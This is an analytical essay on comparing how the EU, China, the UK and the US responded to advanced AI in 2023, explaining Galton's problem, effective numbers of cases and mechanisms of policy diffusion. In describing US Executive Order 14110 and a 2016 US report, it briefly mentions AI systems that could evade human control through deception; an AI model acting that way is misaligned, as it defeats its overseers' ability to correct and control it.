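# Policy diffusion and the limits of comparing national AI responses in 2023

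## What comparing national AI policies in 2023 is supposed to show

Governments have published national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, when Canada released what is widely regarded as the first. For about five years these documents dealt mostly with economic growth, research and ethics. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write, summarise and program on request. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Over the year after its release, the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and the United States all took new but noticeably different measures on advanced AI. The EU negotiated a law, and China issued rules for companies that offer chatbots and similar services. The UK set up an expert team and hosted a summit, while the US obtained promises from companies and then issued a presidential order.

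Political scientists often look for causes by comparing governments. If several governments face the same problem and react differently, something about them ought to explain the difference. Each unit compared is a case (a bloc like the EU can count as one), and a comparison of only a handful of cases is called a small-N comparison. The four responses of 2023 are tempting to compare because they seem relevant to the older puzzle of why governments had until then paid so little attention to the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe.

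### The earlier neglect

Before 2023, officials treated AI mainly as a matter of competitiveness and ethics, and government policy almost entirely neglected catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, either because someone misuses an AI system (to develop a biological weapon, for example) or because its developers lose control of it.

People had been voicing such fears for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces British concern about catastrophic risk back to around 2012 and cites warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. In 2016 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, described the scenario in which super-intelligent machines escape human control in a report called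 *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away, and it concluded that long-term worries of this kind "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems already in view, and funding research on the longer-term ones.

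The definition includes the word "near" because of documents like the UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. Most of the strategy concerns making Britain an AI superpower and building public trust in the technology. But in a short passage towards the end, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a broadly capable AI whose aims do not match human ones. The last of its ten planned actions on governance was to work with defence and security officials and researchers on preventing catastrophic risks.

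Counts across many countries roughly fit this picture. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies from 2017 to 2025 and found ethical use of AI in 68, the goal of becoming an AI leader in 59 and national security in only 15. National security is a rough stand-in for catastrophic risk, and Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments may keep it for separate defence documents. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports a much higher figure for national security, 45% of strategies, against 95% for economic competitiveness. The share evidently depends on the sample and the coding, but security comes far behind the economy in both counts.

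### What the four governments did

The EU was already negotiating an AI law when 2023 began. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, and ChatGPT fitted that design badly because a general-purpose model can have many uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament added provisions on general-purpose systems. Talks between the Parliament and the member states then stalled over how to regulate these models, according to the Data Protection Report (2023), a legal news site. The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 9 December. Their last session took 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* by Thierry Breton (2023), the responsible commissioner. Under the deal, as EUbusiness summarised it, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to evaluate them, test them by simulated attack, report serious incidents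 to the Commission and keep them secure. These requirements cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that only a handful of models exceeded at the time.

China was the first of the four to have binding rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The government published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. On 10 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. TAGAlliances (2023), an alliance of law firms, judged the final text softer and friendlier to business than the draft. The rules apply to companies that offer such services to the public. They deal mostly with content and data, and do not cover loss of control over an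 AI system. Providers must keep output within the state's political limits and train on lawfully obtained data, and a service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment.

The British government changed course during 2023. In a white paper that March, it kept to regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and called specific action on foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) premature. It also put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, at first largely to build national capability. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed the severity of existential risk with the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June he announced an international AI Safety Summit, and the government turned the taskforce towards safety under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had publicly warned against a race to build ever more general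 AI. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the 2023 term for the most capable general-purpose models, and in November it became the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that month, China and the US both endorsed a declaration on frontier AI. Sunak proposed no new law, and had said a few days earlier that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

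In the US, Congress was still at an early stage of debating AI safeguards, so President Joe Biden used the powers he already had, starting with persuasion. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet of 21 July, lists commitments by seven companies to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, protect the numerical weights of their models, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110. A large part of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), concerns discrimination, workers, consumers and privacy. The order also clearly uses catastrophic-risk framing, which treats advanced AI as a possible source of very large-scale harm. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" includes models that could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical,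 biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of such models report their training activities and safety tests to the government. Until officials set finer criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

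### Candidate causes of the neglect

At least five explanations for the earlier neglect are plausible, and they can overlap.

The simplest explanation is that officials had no visible warning before 2023. Books and speeches had raised the danger, but no AI system in public use looked dangerous in the relevant way, and the American committee of 2016 put human-level AI decades away. By 2023 politicians could see for themselves what AI could do. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes a president who had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had learned that three seconds of a voice were enough to clone it. A senior aide called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

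Governments also had little in-house expertise to judge the risk. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2022 assessment by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which listed a lack of AI expertise among the obstacles to the government's regulatory plans. As late as October 2023, Sunak complained that only the people building frontier models were testing them.

Economic rivalry would explain why even a government that understood the danger might not act, because caution might give a rival the lead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory group set up by Congress, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and advised lawmakers to be careful about regulating. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, find the same motive in China's national AI plan, which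 explicitly aims to increase competitiveness. They add that states with less regulation may gain an advantage, which could start a race to the bottom.

Political demand was also weak. The harms legislators heard about were biased algorithms, manipulation on social media and lost jobs. A House of Lords committee did consider superintelligent machines in 2018, but decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". Demand for action on AI grew in 2023, but not all of it concerned catastrophe. Boak and O'Brien report that labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House about harms that were already happening.

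A government might also have understood the danger but lacked institutions that could act on it. Britain had divided responsibility for AI among sector regulators, and the government admitted in its 2021 strategy that issues could "fall between the gaps". The country also changed prime minister three times between 2019 and 2022, and policy work stopped and restarted with the changes. One of those prime ministers, Boris Johnson, had asked at the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would mean "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed at the time.

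### The argument in four premises

The responses of 2023 look like a way to choose among these causes. Step by step, the argument goes as follows.

1. The four governments differed in these conditions: in what warning reached them, what expertise they had, how hard rivalry pressed on them, what their publics demanded and what their institutions could do.
2. Their responses in 2023 differed.
3. Each response reflects that government's own conditions.
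4. What ended the neglect shows what had sustained it.

Therefore, the pattern of responses identifies the causes of the neglect.

The argument is strongest when it relies on timing. ChatGPT was a common shock, an event that reaches many governments at once. This is much like an experiment in which several subjects receive the same stimulus, so any difference in their reactions has to come from the subjects. The reactions do seem to fit each government's circumstances. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the UK lacks the US's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight, and the UK focused on convening others and testing models. The US is home to many of the leading developers, and its president could call them to the White House. The EU was already considering a bill and amended it. China's officials, in the middle of a technological contest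 with the US, softened their own draft in favour of business.

A defender of the argument can also use each government's history to rule out causes. Biden's reporting rules rest on a statute from 1950, so the US government arguably had the legal power to demand such reports all along. If so, weak institutions did not hold the US back, and a lack of warning or of political demand looks likelier. In Britain, Johnson had warned of murderous machines in 2019 and his government had written catastrophic risk into the 2021 strategy, so some awareness at the top was evidently not enough. Sunak added money, specialist staff and his own attention, which suggests that expertise and political demand had been missing. China's officials had a draft ready within five months of ChatGPT's release, so they could act fast. If their rules still did not address loss of control, then a visible warning and capable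 institutions are not enough to bring it in, and economic rivalry becomes a likelier explanation.

On this version, the neglect may have had different causes in different countries, and the comparison would show which cause applied in each. That would help anyone who wants governments to notice the next danger sooner, because hiring experts and building public demand are different projects.

Interdependence threatens the third premise, that each response reflects a government's own conditions. The premise holds only if the government would have adopted much the same policy without the influence of other governments. Yet in its July fact sheet the White House named 20 governments it had already consulted on the company commitments, including those of the UK, France and Germany, and Biden signed his order two days before the British summit, as the law firm Linklaters (2023) noted. Cases that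 borrow from one another are not independent evidence for a cause, which social scientists call Galton's problem. Even so, Tallberg and colleagues found that most research on AI governance examined national policy, although by one inventory international organisations launched more AI governance initiatives than national authorities did between 2015 and 2021 (166 against 154).

The fourth premise would need separate support even if the four governments had never communicated. It assumes that they did not act earlier because whatever made them act in 2023 was absent. A ringing phone can wake someone, but its earlier silence need not be why he was asleep. Support for the premise has to come from evidence of what officials knew before 2023, what they considered and why they set it aside.

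## Independent cases and Galton's problem

To say that each government's response reflects its own conditions is to claim that the responses are independent of one another. The classic dispute over such claims was about marriage customs.

### Tylor's count and Galton's question

In 1888 the English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor read a paper to the Anthropological Institute in London, hoping to persuade physicists, chemists and biologists that human institutions could be studied exactly. The published version, *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), tabulated the marriage and family customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often any two of them occurred together. Tylor called these associations "adhesions".

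One of the customs, found among a little over thirty peoples, was naming a parent after a child, such as calling a man "father of Mary". Another, which Tylor recorded for 45 peoples, was a rule that a husband must avoid his wife's relatives, sometimes never speaking to them. If the two customs were unrelated, about 45 × 30 ÷ 350 peoples, or roughly four, should have had both, but Tylor found fourteen. He also found 22 peoples who named parents after children and had husbands live among their wives' families, where he expected eleven. From such excesses he inferred causes "acting over the whole range of mankind". The historian George Stocking explains in *Tylor, Edward Burnett* (1968) that Tylor took the pattern as support for a popular theory of the time, in which societies evolve from maternal to paternal institutions.

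Fourteen against four is impressive only if the fourteen peoples developed the combination independently. Francis Galton, a statistician who heard the paper, asked whether some of them might have borrowed both customs from a neighbour or inherited them from a common ancestor. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) report in *Parasites and politics* that Galton described customs from a common source as duplicate copies of one original. Suppose that ten of the fourteen peoples descended from a single people that had both customs. The table would then contain only five independent observations of the combination, and the case for a universal cause would be much weaker.

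Tylor left borrowing out of the count even though he had already written about it. According to Stocking, he had tried in an 1865 book to separate customs that peoples invented independently from those that passed between them. In 1878 he argued, partly from the likeness between the Aztec game patolli and the Indian game pachisi, that Mexican civilisation owed a great deal to Asia.

### From peoples to states

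The anthropologist Raoul Naroll named Galton's problem and proposed the first statistical solutions. His *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* (1961) distinguished "historical" associations, which come from borrowing or common descent, from "functional" ones, in which one custom helps cause the other, and allowed for mixtures of the two. Political scientists faced the same problem whenever they correlated, for example, wealth with stability across countries, because countries borrow and inherit too.

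Ross and Homer (1976), in *Galton's Problem in Cross-National Research*, tried to find out how much this mattered by adapting a method of Naroll's to a set of African states. They paired each state with another it had some tie to, such as a neighbour or a state with the same colonial language, and measured how well the partner's score on a trait predicted the state's own. They took a close match as a sign of diffusion. Then they recalculated the correlations between traits while holding the partners' scores constant, to see what remained.

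Being neighbours mattered more than whether a state's colonial language was French or English. The correction also strengthened some correlations, although most researchers had assumed that diffusion makes correlations look too strong. Ross and Homer found that the correlation between communal conflict and defence spending rose from 0.40 to 0.73 after the correction. A state's defence spending closely followed its partner's (0.63), while its communal conflict hardly followed its partner's (0.16). States with more conflict also tended to have partners that spent a little less on defence, so the influence of the partner's budget partly hid the link between a state's own conflict and its own spending. Unexpectedly, states' legal systems tended to differ from those of their partners. Ross and Homer suggested that governments might avoid repeating the defects they saw in neighbouring states, though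 they did not rule out an unmeasured third factor.

Ross and Homer also reworked a well-known study of economic development and political instability in 84 nations. They picked nine of its countries from different parts of the world, including Norway, Ghana, Thailand and El Salvador, hoping that such different countries had borrowed little from one another. In ordinary correlations across the nine, only income and telephones per head still had a statistically significant relationship with instability. They concluded that research which ignored diffusion might have reached incomplete or incorrect conclusions. Their method does not support a much stronger claim, since neighbours can resemble each other because they share a climate or an economy, without either having copied the other. Ross and Homer also cite a more direct test of Tylor's subject, the anthropologist Harold Driver's 1966 re-examination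 of residence rules and the avoidance of in-laws among 277 peoples of North America. Driver found that geography and history explained the association better than its psychological or practical function did.

Jahn (2006), in *Globalization as 'Galton's Problem'*, argued that globalisation is itself a form of diffusion, because it shifts politicians' attention from domestic to international matters. He was responding to a colleague's remark that globalisation might make country comparisons obsolete. Jahn examined social spending in sixteen highly developed welfare states and found that globalisation had been highly influential since the late 1980s, but not before. If so, these countries were closer to being independent cases in 1975 than in 1995, and a comparison that was sound for the earlier period may not be sound for the later one.

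Political scientists had known of the problem all along, but according to Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, they mostly treated it as an annoyance until some of them began to study how governments influence each other as a subject in its own right. Other fields have been slower. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited articles that compare countries' economic development or cultural values. They found that 42% of the articles on development and 8% of those on values contained at least one analysis that tried to account for links between nations. They found no sign that the practice had become more common over time.

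### False precision

Links between cases cause two problems, and the remedy for one may not help with the other. The simpler problem is false precision, where a researcher overestimates how much evidence there is. Researchers usually express this as the effective number of cases. *Effective Sample Size*, a paper about genetic studies with related subjects, defines it as the number of independent cases that would estimate an average with the same variance as the linked cases (variance is the usual measure of how widely an estimate scatters).

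Suppose that a researcher scores n governments on how strictly they treat advanced AI, and takes the average. Call the variance of a single score v. If the governments are independent, the average has a variance of v/n. Now let every pair of governments have the same correlation r, where 0 means that their scores are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the total then consists of n separate variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. These add up to nv(1 + (n − 1)r). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is what one would get from this many independent governments:

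effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula also applies outside politics. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated attempts by an AI model at the same problem, and *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) derives it for experiments with prices.

Four governments with a correlation of 0.6 count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4 independent cases. Adding more governments hardly helps. Even 28 of them, at a correlation of 0.5, count as 28 / (1 + 27 × 0.5), or about 1.9. As the number of governments grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, all the governments in the world would count as slightly fewer than two.

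| Correlation between cases | 4 cases count as | 28 cases count as | Upper limit for any number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 28 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All these correlations are illustrative, because r is unknown for the AI policies of 2023 and four outcomes are far too few to estimate it. The effective number also depends on how it is defined. *Designing Independent Variation* notes that another common measure uses r² instead of r when all cases are equally correlated, which would change 1.4 to 1.9. The result is best read as somewhere between one and two.

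More importantly for the 2023 argument, the formula concerns an average level. It measures how much a researcher can learn from four governments about governments in general, not about the differences between the four. If something shifts all four scores by the same amount, the shift cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from another. With a correlation of r, the difference between two scores has a variance of 2v(1 − r). That is 2v for independent governments and only 0.8v at r = 0.6, so links that affect every government equally make a comparison more precise.

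The discount for non-independent cases applies to claims about the general level of government alarm in 2023, but not to questions about why governments differed. It applies in full if someone counts the alarm of four governments after ChatGPT appeared as four confirmations that governments had previously lacked a visible warning. A shift common to Britain and China does not undermine the question of why Britain convened a summit while China wrote binding rules.

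But links between governments are rarely equal. If four governments form a club and influence one another but not the four outside it, the influence does not cancel out when a researcher compares members with outsiders. With a correlation of 0.6 within each group and none between the groups, each group of four again gives the comparison about as much information as 1.4 independent governments.

### False attribution

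Unequal links can also lead a researcher to credit the wrong cause. Suppose four of eight governments belong to a club, and only those four adopt a new AI policy. A researcher notices that the members also have more technical experts on staff and concludes that expertise produced the policy.

If all eight governments decided alone and membership made no difference, any four of them were equally likely to be the adopters. There are 70 ways to choose four governments from eight, and only one picks out exactly the members, so the chance of such a perfect split is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. Most researchers would reject coincidence as an explanation. But if each group decided as one, because its members copied a leader or agreed on a line together, there were only two decisions. Given that one group adopted the policy and the other did not, the chance that the adopters were the club is 1 in 2. The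 researcher's table has the same eight rows in both cases, so the researcher cannot tell from it which one occurred.

In the second story, the club's leader may have adopted the policy for reasons unrelated to expertise, and the other members followed. Expertise fits the pattern perfectly because the members share it, but so does anything else that they share and outsiders lack, such as wealth, a language or a trade agreement. Adding more members would not help the researcher choose between these explanations, since each new member would have all of these traits too.

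A member government can refuse to follow the leader, and if those with experts are the ones that agree, expertise has affected the outcome. This is often true, and it puts most actual cases somewhere between independent decisions and pure copying. If the eight governments decided in pairs, for instance, with two pairs inside the club and two outside, there were four decisions, and the chance of the perfect split is 1 in 6. But expertise then explains why a government was willing to adopt a policy that already existed elsewhere, and a government may well accept a policy that it would never have devised itself.

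Claessens and colleagues produced the same effect in simulated data for 236 nations. Their two variables had no causal connection, but each tended to have similar values in nearby nations. If nations were independent, a standard regression would wrongly find a relationship in about 5% of such datasets. When geographic closeness accounted for 80% of the variation in both variables, the regression wrongly found one in up to 77%. Each variable formed a few large patches on the map, and such patches often overlap by chance. Similarity between nations with related languages had a smaller effect, raising the rate to 36%.

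The same problem occurs in real data. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published correlations between national characteristics, accounting for distance between countries and related languages, six became compatible with no relationship. They reanalysed only the simplest version of most of these results, so this does not refute the original articles. Bromham and colleagues found something similar for a theory that links infectious disease to politics. Countries with more parasites seem to be less democratic and more authoritarian, but these associations were weak or absent once the researchers accounted for which countries were neighbours or had related cultures.

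These examples all concern similarities, whereas the argument about 2023 relies on differences. Differences do not prove that governments acted independently. The African states whose legal systems differed from their partners' may have been reacting to those partners. A British government that chose light regulation because the EU was writing a strict law would look the same in a table as one that followed its own preferences. Braun and Gilardi define diffusion as a process in which governments' choices depend on each other, so convergence is only one possible outcome.

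### How the problem differs from other errors

Galton's problem is easy to confuse with three more familiar problems. One is sampling error, which occurs when, for example, a researcher who examines 20 countries out of 200 happens to pick unusual ones. A larger sample reduces this error and studying all 200 removes it, but neither step makes the countries independent. The anthropologist Melvin Ember once proposed that random sampling was enough, even if some of the sampled societies were in close contact. Ross and Homer cite two replies that they think expose the weakness of this view. In any case, the EU, China, the UK and the US are four of the most important governments in AI policy, not a random sample, and collecting more data on each would not remove the links between them.

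An omitted variable is something the researcher failed to measure that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Bromham and colleagues mention the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel prizes, which probably reflects national wealth. That correlation would mislead a researcher even if the countries had no contact with one another, whereas Galton's problem involves connections between the cases. The two problems overlap because a researcher can treat another government's policy as an omitted variable, as Ross and Homer's pairing method does. The difference affects where to look for the missing information. A government's own statistics may include an omitted variable, but evidence of borrowing is more likely to turn up in letters, visits and shared drafts.

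Selecting cases by their outcome is a separate problem from non-independence. Someone who studies only governments that took action on AI in 2023 cannot learn what distinguishes them from governments that did nothing, even if each government made its decision independently. In practice the two problems occur together, because researchers are drawn to prominent governments, which spend a lot of time talking to each other.

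### The remedies and the cases they need

By 1976, researchers had proposed so many solutions that Ross and Homer joked about how hard it was to count them, since one could not tell which were independent inventions and which came from a common original. Ross and Homer report two general types. In "sampling" solutions, a researcher chooses cases that are unlikely to have influenced each other. In "additional variables" solutions, the researcher measures the links between cases and includes them in the analysis.

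Anthropologists have tried the sampling solution on a large scale with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 cultures chosen to avoid close relatives and neighbours. According to Bromham and colleagues, this reduces the problem without solving it. The sample includes both Maori and Fijians, for example, who resemble each other far more than either resembles the Turks, and analyses suggest that about half of its variables still show traces of common descent or proximity. Other researchers combine countries into a few world regions and treat each region as one case. As *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* notes, that leaves six to ten data points, and correlations from such small samples are unreliable and often exaggerated.

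A researcher studying the AI policies of 2023 would be unlikely to find even six to ten independent cases. Starting with China, the US, the UK and the EU, a researcher who wanted distant cases might keep only China and the US, but both took part in the British summit. Replacing the UK or the EU with countries less involved in these discussions would bring in governments with few or no leading AI developers to regulate, which would change the research question. Geographic distance is also a poor guide to independence, because officials can read another government's draft law the day it is published.

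Modelling the links between cases keeps all the cases, but the analysis must then estimate more from the same data. Claessens and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data for 236 nations. When nearby nations were strongly alike, an analysis with a separate baseline for each continent still reported a relationship in 35% of the datasets that contained none. Controlling for the average of the supposed cause among all nations within 2,000 kilometres lowered this false positive rate to 6%, but the analysis then often missed real relationships of moderate size. The best compromise was to estimate how quickly resemblance fades with distance. This method found at least 80% of the real relationships of moderate size, but its false positive rate was still 23% when nearby nations were strongly alike.

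Four governments provide almost no data for estimating how governments influence one another. They form six pairs, and influence can run either way within each pair, so a full model has twelve possible effects to explain four outcomes, even before it includes the domestic conditions that the researcher wanted to study. Claessens and colleagues did not simulate the kind of links that mattered in 2023. They modelled distance and ancestry, and warned that modern flows of people and information would need additional controls.

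A third option, which Ross and Homer attribute to several other researchers, is to keep the simple comparison but reduce the number of cases to an effective number. This requires an estimate of r, and it would not strengthen a weak comparison. If two of four independent governments adopt a policy, there are six possible pairs of adopters, so even a perfect match between the policy and some domestic condition would occur by chance 1 time in 6. Social scientists usually look for a probability of 1 in 20 or lower. Allowing for borrowing weakens the result further, and four cases also leave room for too many explanations.

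According to Ross and Homer, the political scientist Arend Lijphart concluded from Galton's problem in 1975 that researchers should compare fewer countries, because they can then notice details that disappear in a large table. For the governments of 2023, those details would have to include what each government knew about the others' plans and when it found out.

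## Policy diffusion and the ways governments influence each other

A government that learns of another's plans may copy them, try to improve on them, undercut them, or decide that another government is already dealing with the problem. Political scientists study all of these reactions as policy diffusion.

### Influence and similarity

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, count a policy change as diffusion whenever earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's own. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, therefore distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, in which policies grow more alike over time. Diffusion can lead to convergence, but convergence can also occur without it.

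Occasionally, a policy's text shows that it was copied from another country. Gilardi retells the case of Venezuela, which copied Mexico's tax blacklist so closely that the Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list.

Most similarities are much weaker evidence that one government influenced another. Faveri and Bhasin found support for national research in 71 of the 74 AI strategies they coded, but governments can think of funding research without a foreign example. They warn that an analyst without a timeline can mistake independent responses made at the same time for the results of communication or coercion.

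Braun and Gilardi use the term spurious diffusion for the spread of similar policies that looks like mutual influence but comes from separate reactions to similar conditions. Their example is the spread of American legal style around the world. Two political scientists had argued that economic liberalisation and fragmented political power pushed each country towards it separately, without countries copying the US or one another. Braun and Gilardi point out that this explanation assumes the problem has a natural solution, since many governments would otherwise be unlikely to reach the same answer independently. They call this assumption questionable but defensible. It is easier to defend for broad ideas than for unusual details. Two governments might separately conclude that someone should test powerful AI models. They are less likely to separately choose the number of arithmetic operations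 used in training as the measure of power, although both could have got it from the same researchers.

Similarity between policies is a poor guide to whether one government borrowed from another, even where researchers can measure it well. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use. They scored each pair of lists from 0 to 1 by how many kinds of information both requested. Chile and Colombia had the most similar lists, which looks like regional borrowing, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's list and a multi-country list from another region. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone cannot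 establish borrowing. The score would also miss cases where officials borrowed the idea of a register but designed their own form.

A common shock, such as the release of ChatGPT, may explain why all four governments were working on AI in the same year without showing how far each one's response depended on the others. As Simmons and colleagues point out, each government must still decide how to respond to a shock, and it can look at the others while deciding.

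### The mechanisms

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. Braun and Gilardi add cooperation, which they pair with competition.

Learning means that a government uses other countries' experience to estimate what a policy would do. Gilardi describes a study of children's health insurance in the United States, which found that states were more likely to imitate other states whose programmes had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. Governments do not always learn this carefully. After Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, savings rose, and other Latin American governments copied the reform because they thought it had succeeded. It later became clear that savings had risen mainly for other reasons. Governments also learn selectively. A study introduced by Simmons and colleagues found that rich countries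 cut public employment after seeing evidence that cuts helped the economy, but gave much less weight to evidence that a larger public sector helped it.

In 2023 officials had almost no results to learn from, because the new AI rules were a few months old or not yet in force. But Simmons and colleagues also count a change of goals as learning, and new arguments can change goals just as new data can. One government could persuade another that a danger deserved attention without evidence that its own policy worked.

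Competition means that governments adjust their policies to attract or keep economic resources. The best-known finding concerns bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. According to Gilardi, a country that sells mainly coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one if other countries that sell coffee to Europe have signed, but not if the signatories sell steel to North America. The actions of direct rivals matter more than general openness to trade. Competition can also strengthen regulation. After California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers had to meet them to keep selling there, and a company that already meets a strict standard has a reason to want it adopted at home too. Researchers have found the same effect across borders for labour rights and environmental certificates.

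Policies can spread through cooperation, in which governments gain from having compatible ones. Braun and Gilardi give examples of this but no statistical test. One example is the Bologna process, through which European countries adopted a common sequence of university degrees so that students could move between countries more easily. Simmons and colleagues describe diffusion as typically uncoordinated, so a text that governments write together, such as the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, is a borderline case. This matters little for Galton's problem, because governments that write a policy together are no more independent of each other than governments that copy one.

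Coercion means that a powerful state or organisation attaches rewards or penalties to another government's choice. Gilardi doubts that this is diffusion, because the influence runs from the top down, but includes it because much of the literature does. The clearest evidence comes from countries that wanted to join the EU. By one estimate that Gilardi cites, the prospect of membership explained about 40% of the variation in the quality of regulation among post-communist countries. The evidence on lenders is weaker. Several studies found no relationship between World Bank loans and pension reform, perhaps partly because the Bank concentrates on the most reluctant governments. Hard coercion probably doesn't explain influence among the EU, China, the UK and the US, because none of them was applying to join another or depended on another's loans. A milder form is more plausible, in which a powerful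 country that moves first can make its own policy the obvious one for others to coordinate on, whether or not it intends to.

Emulation means a government adopts a policy because respectable governments have it, whatever its practical effects. Many countries ratified international labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights, for example, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. By 2006, foreign observers monitored over 80% of elections in countries that were not yet secure democracies. Even governments that planned to cheat invited them, because refusing had come to be seen as a sign of cheating.

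These categories overlap. If the International Monetary Fund recommends a reform and a borrower adopts it, the borrower may have given in to pressure or may have believed the Fund's economists. Gilardi notes that researchers have measured emulation, learning and competition with nearly the same indicator, either the number of other countries that have already adopted a policy or the average policy of other countries. This is apparently common, as Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) reviewed 114 studies in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* and found different indicators used for the same mechanism and the same indicators used for different mechanisms. Evidence that governments influenced one another is therefore usually stronger than evidence of how they did it.

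### When a government changes policy

Braun and Gilardi wanted a single account of a government's decision into which all the mechanisms would fit. They start with a government that has a policy i and could replace it with a policy j. Each policy has a payoff, U, which combines the votes it brings with how close it is to what the government wants anyway:

Ui = wVi + (1 − w)Pi

V is the payoff in votes, P is the payoff in policy, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as elections approach. Each policy also has an effectiveness between 0 and 1, which is how far the government expects it to achieve its purpose. Braun and Gilardi write m for the existing policy's effectiveness and n for the alternative's. They multiply each policy's effectiveness by its payoff, Ui or Uj, so keeping the existing policy is worth mUi and having the alternative is worth nUj.

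Getting the new policy is uncertain and costs something. Let p be the probability that the reform succeeds, and C the cost of finding an alternative and putting it in place. If the reform fails, the old policy stays. An attempt is therefore worth

pnUj + (1 − p)mUi − C

and the government makes it if this exceeds mUi. Subtracting mUi from both sides leaves p(nUj − mUi) > C, and dividing by p gives the rule:

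nUj − mUi > C/p

The left side is the gain from the new policy and the right side is the hurdle. A low p raises the hurdle, which is why reform is harder where many actors can block it. (Braun and Gilardi once write that a high p has this effect, but their own inequality shows the opposite.)

Suppose a government's existing approach to AI has m = 0.5 and Ui = 4, so it is worth 2. A new law has n = 0.4 and Uj = 6, so it is worth 2.4, a gain of 0.4. With C = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the threshold for acting is 0.6, so the government does nothing, although it thinks the new law would be better.

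Then another government publishes a law that officials can adapt. Braun and Gilardi observe that latecomers have lower costs because they can rely on policies that already exist elsewhere. If the foreign text halves C to 0.15, the hurdle falls to 0.3 and the government acts, even though it is no more alarmed by the problem than before and expects no more from the law.

Other changes would have had the same result.

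| What changes | Possible reason | Gain | Hurdle | Does the government act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| C falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | Officials can adapt a foreign text | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| n rises from 0.4 to 0.5 | The policy has worked abroad | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Uj rises from 6 to 7 | Allies reward governments that conform | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| m falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | A new technology or a rival's policy weakens existing rules | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
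| p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | The governing party wins a bigger majority | 0.4 | 0.38 | Yes |

The foreign text, the foreign results and the allies' rewards are forms of diffusion, while the bigger majority is a domestic cause. Either diffusion or a domestic cause could lower m. An observer who sees only that the government acted cannot tell which of these happened.

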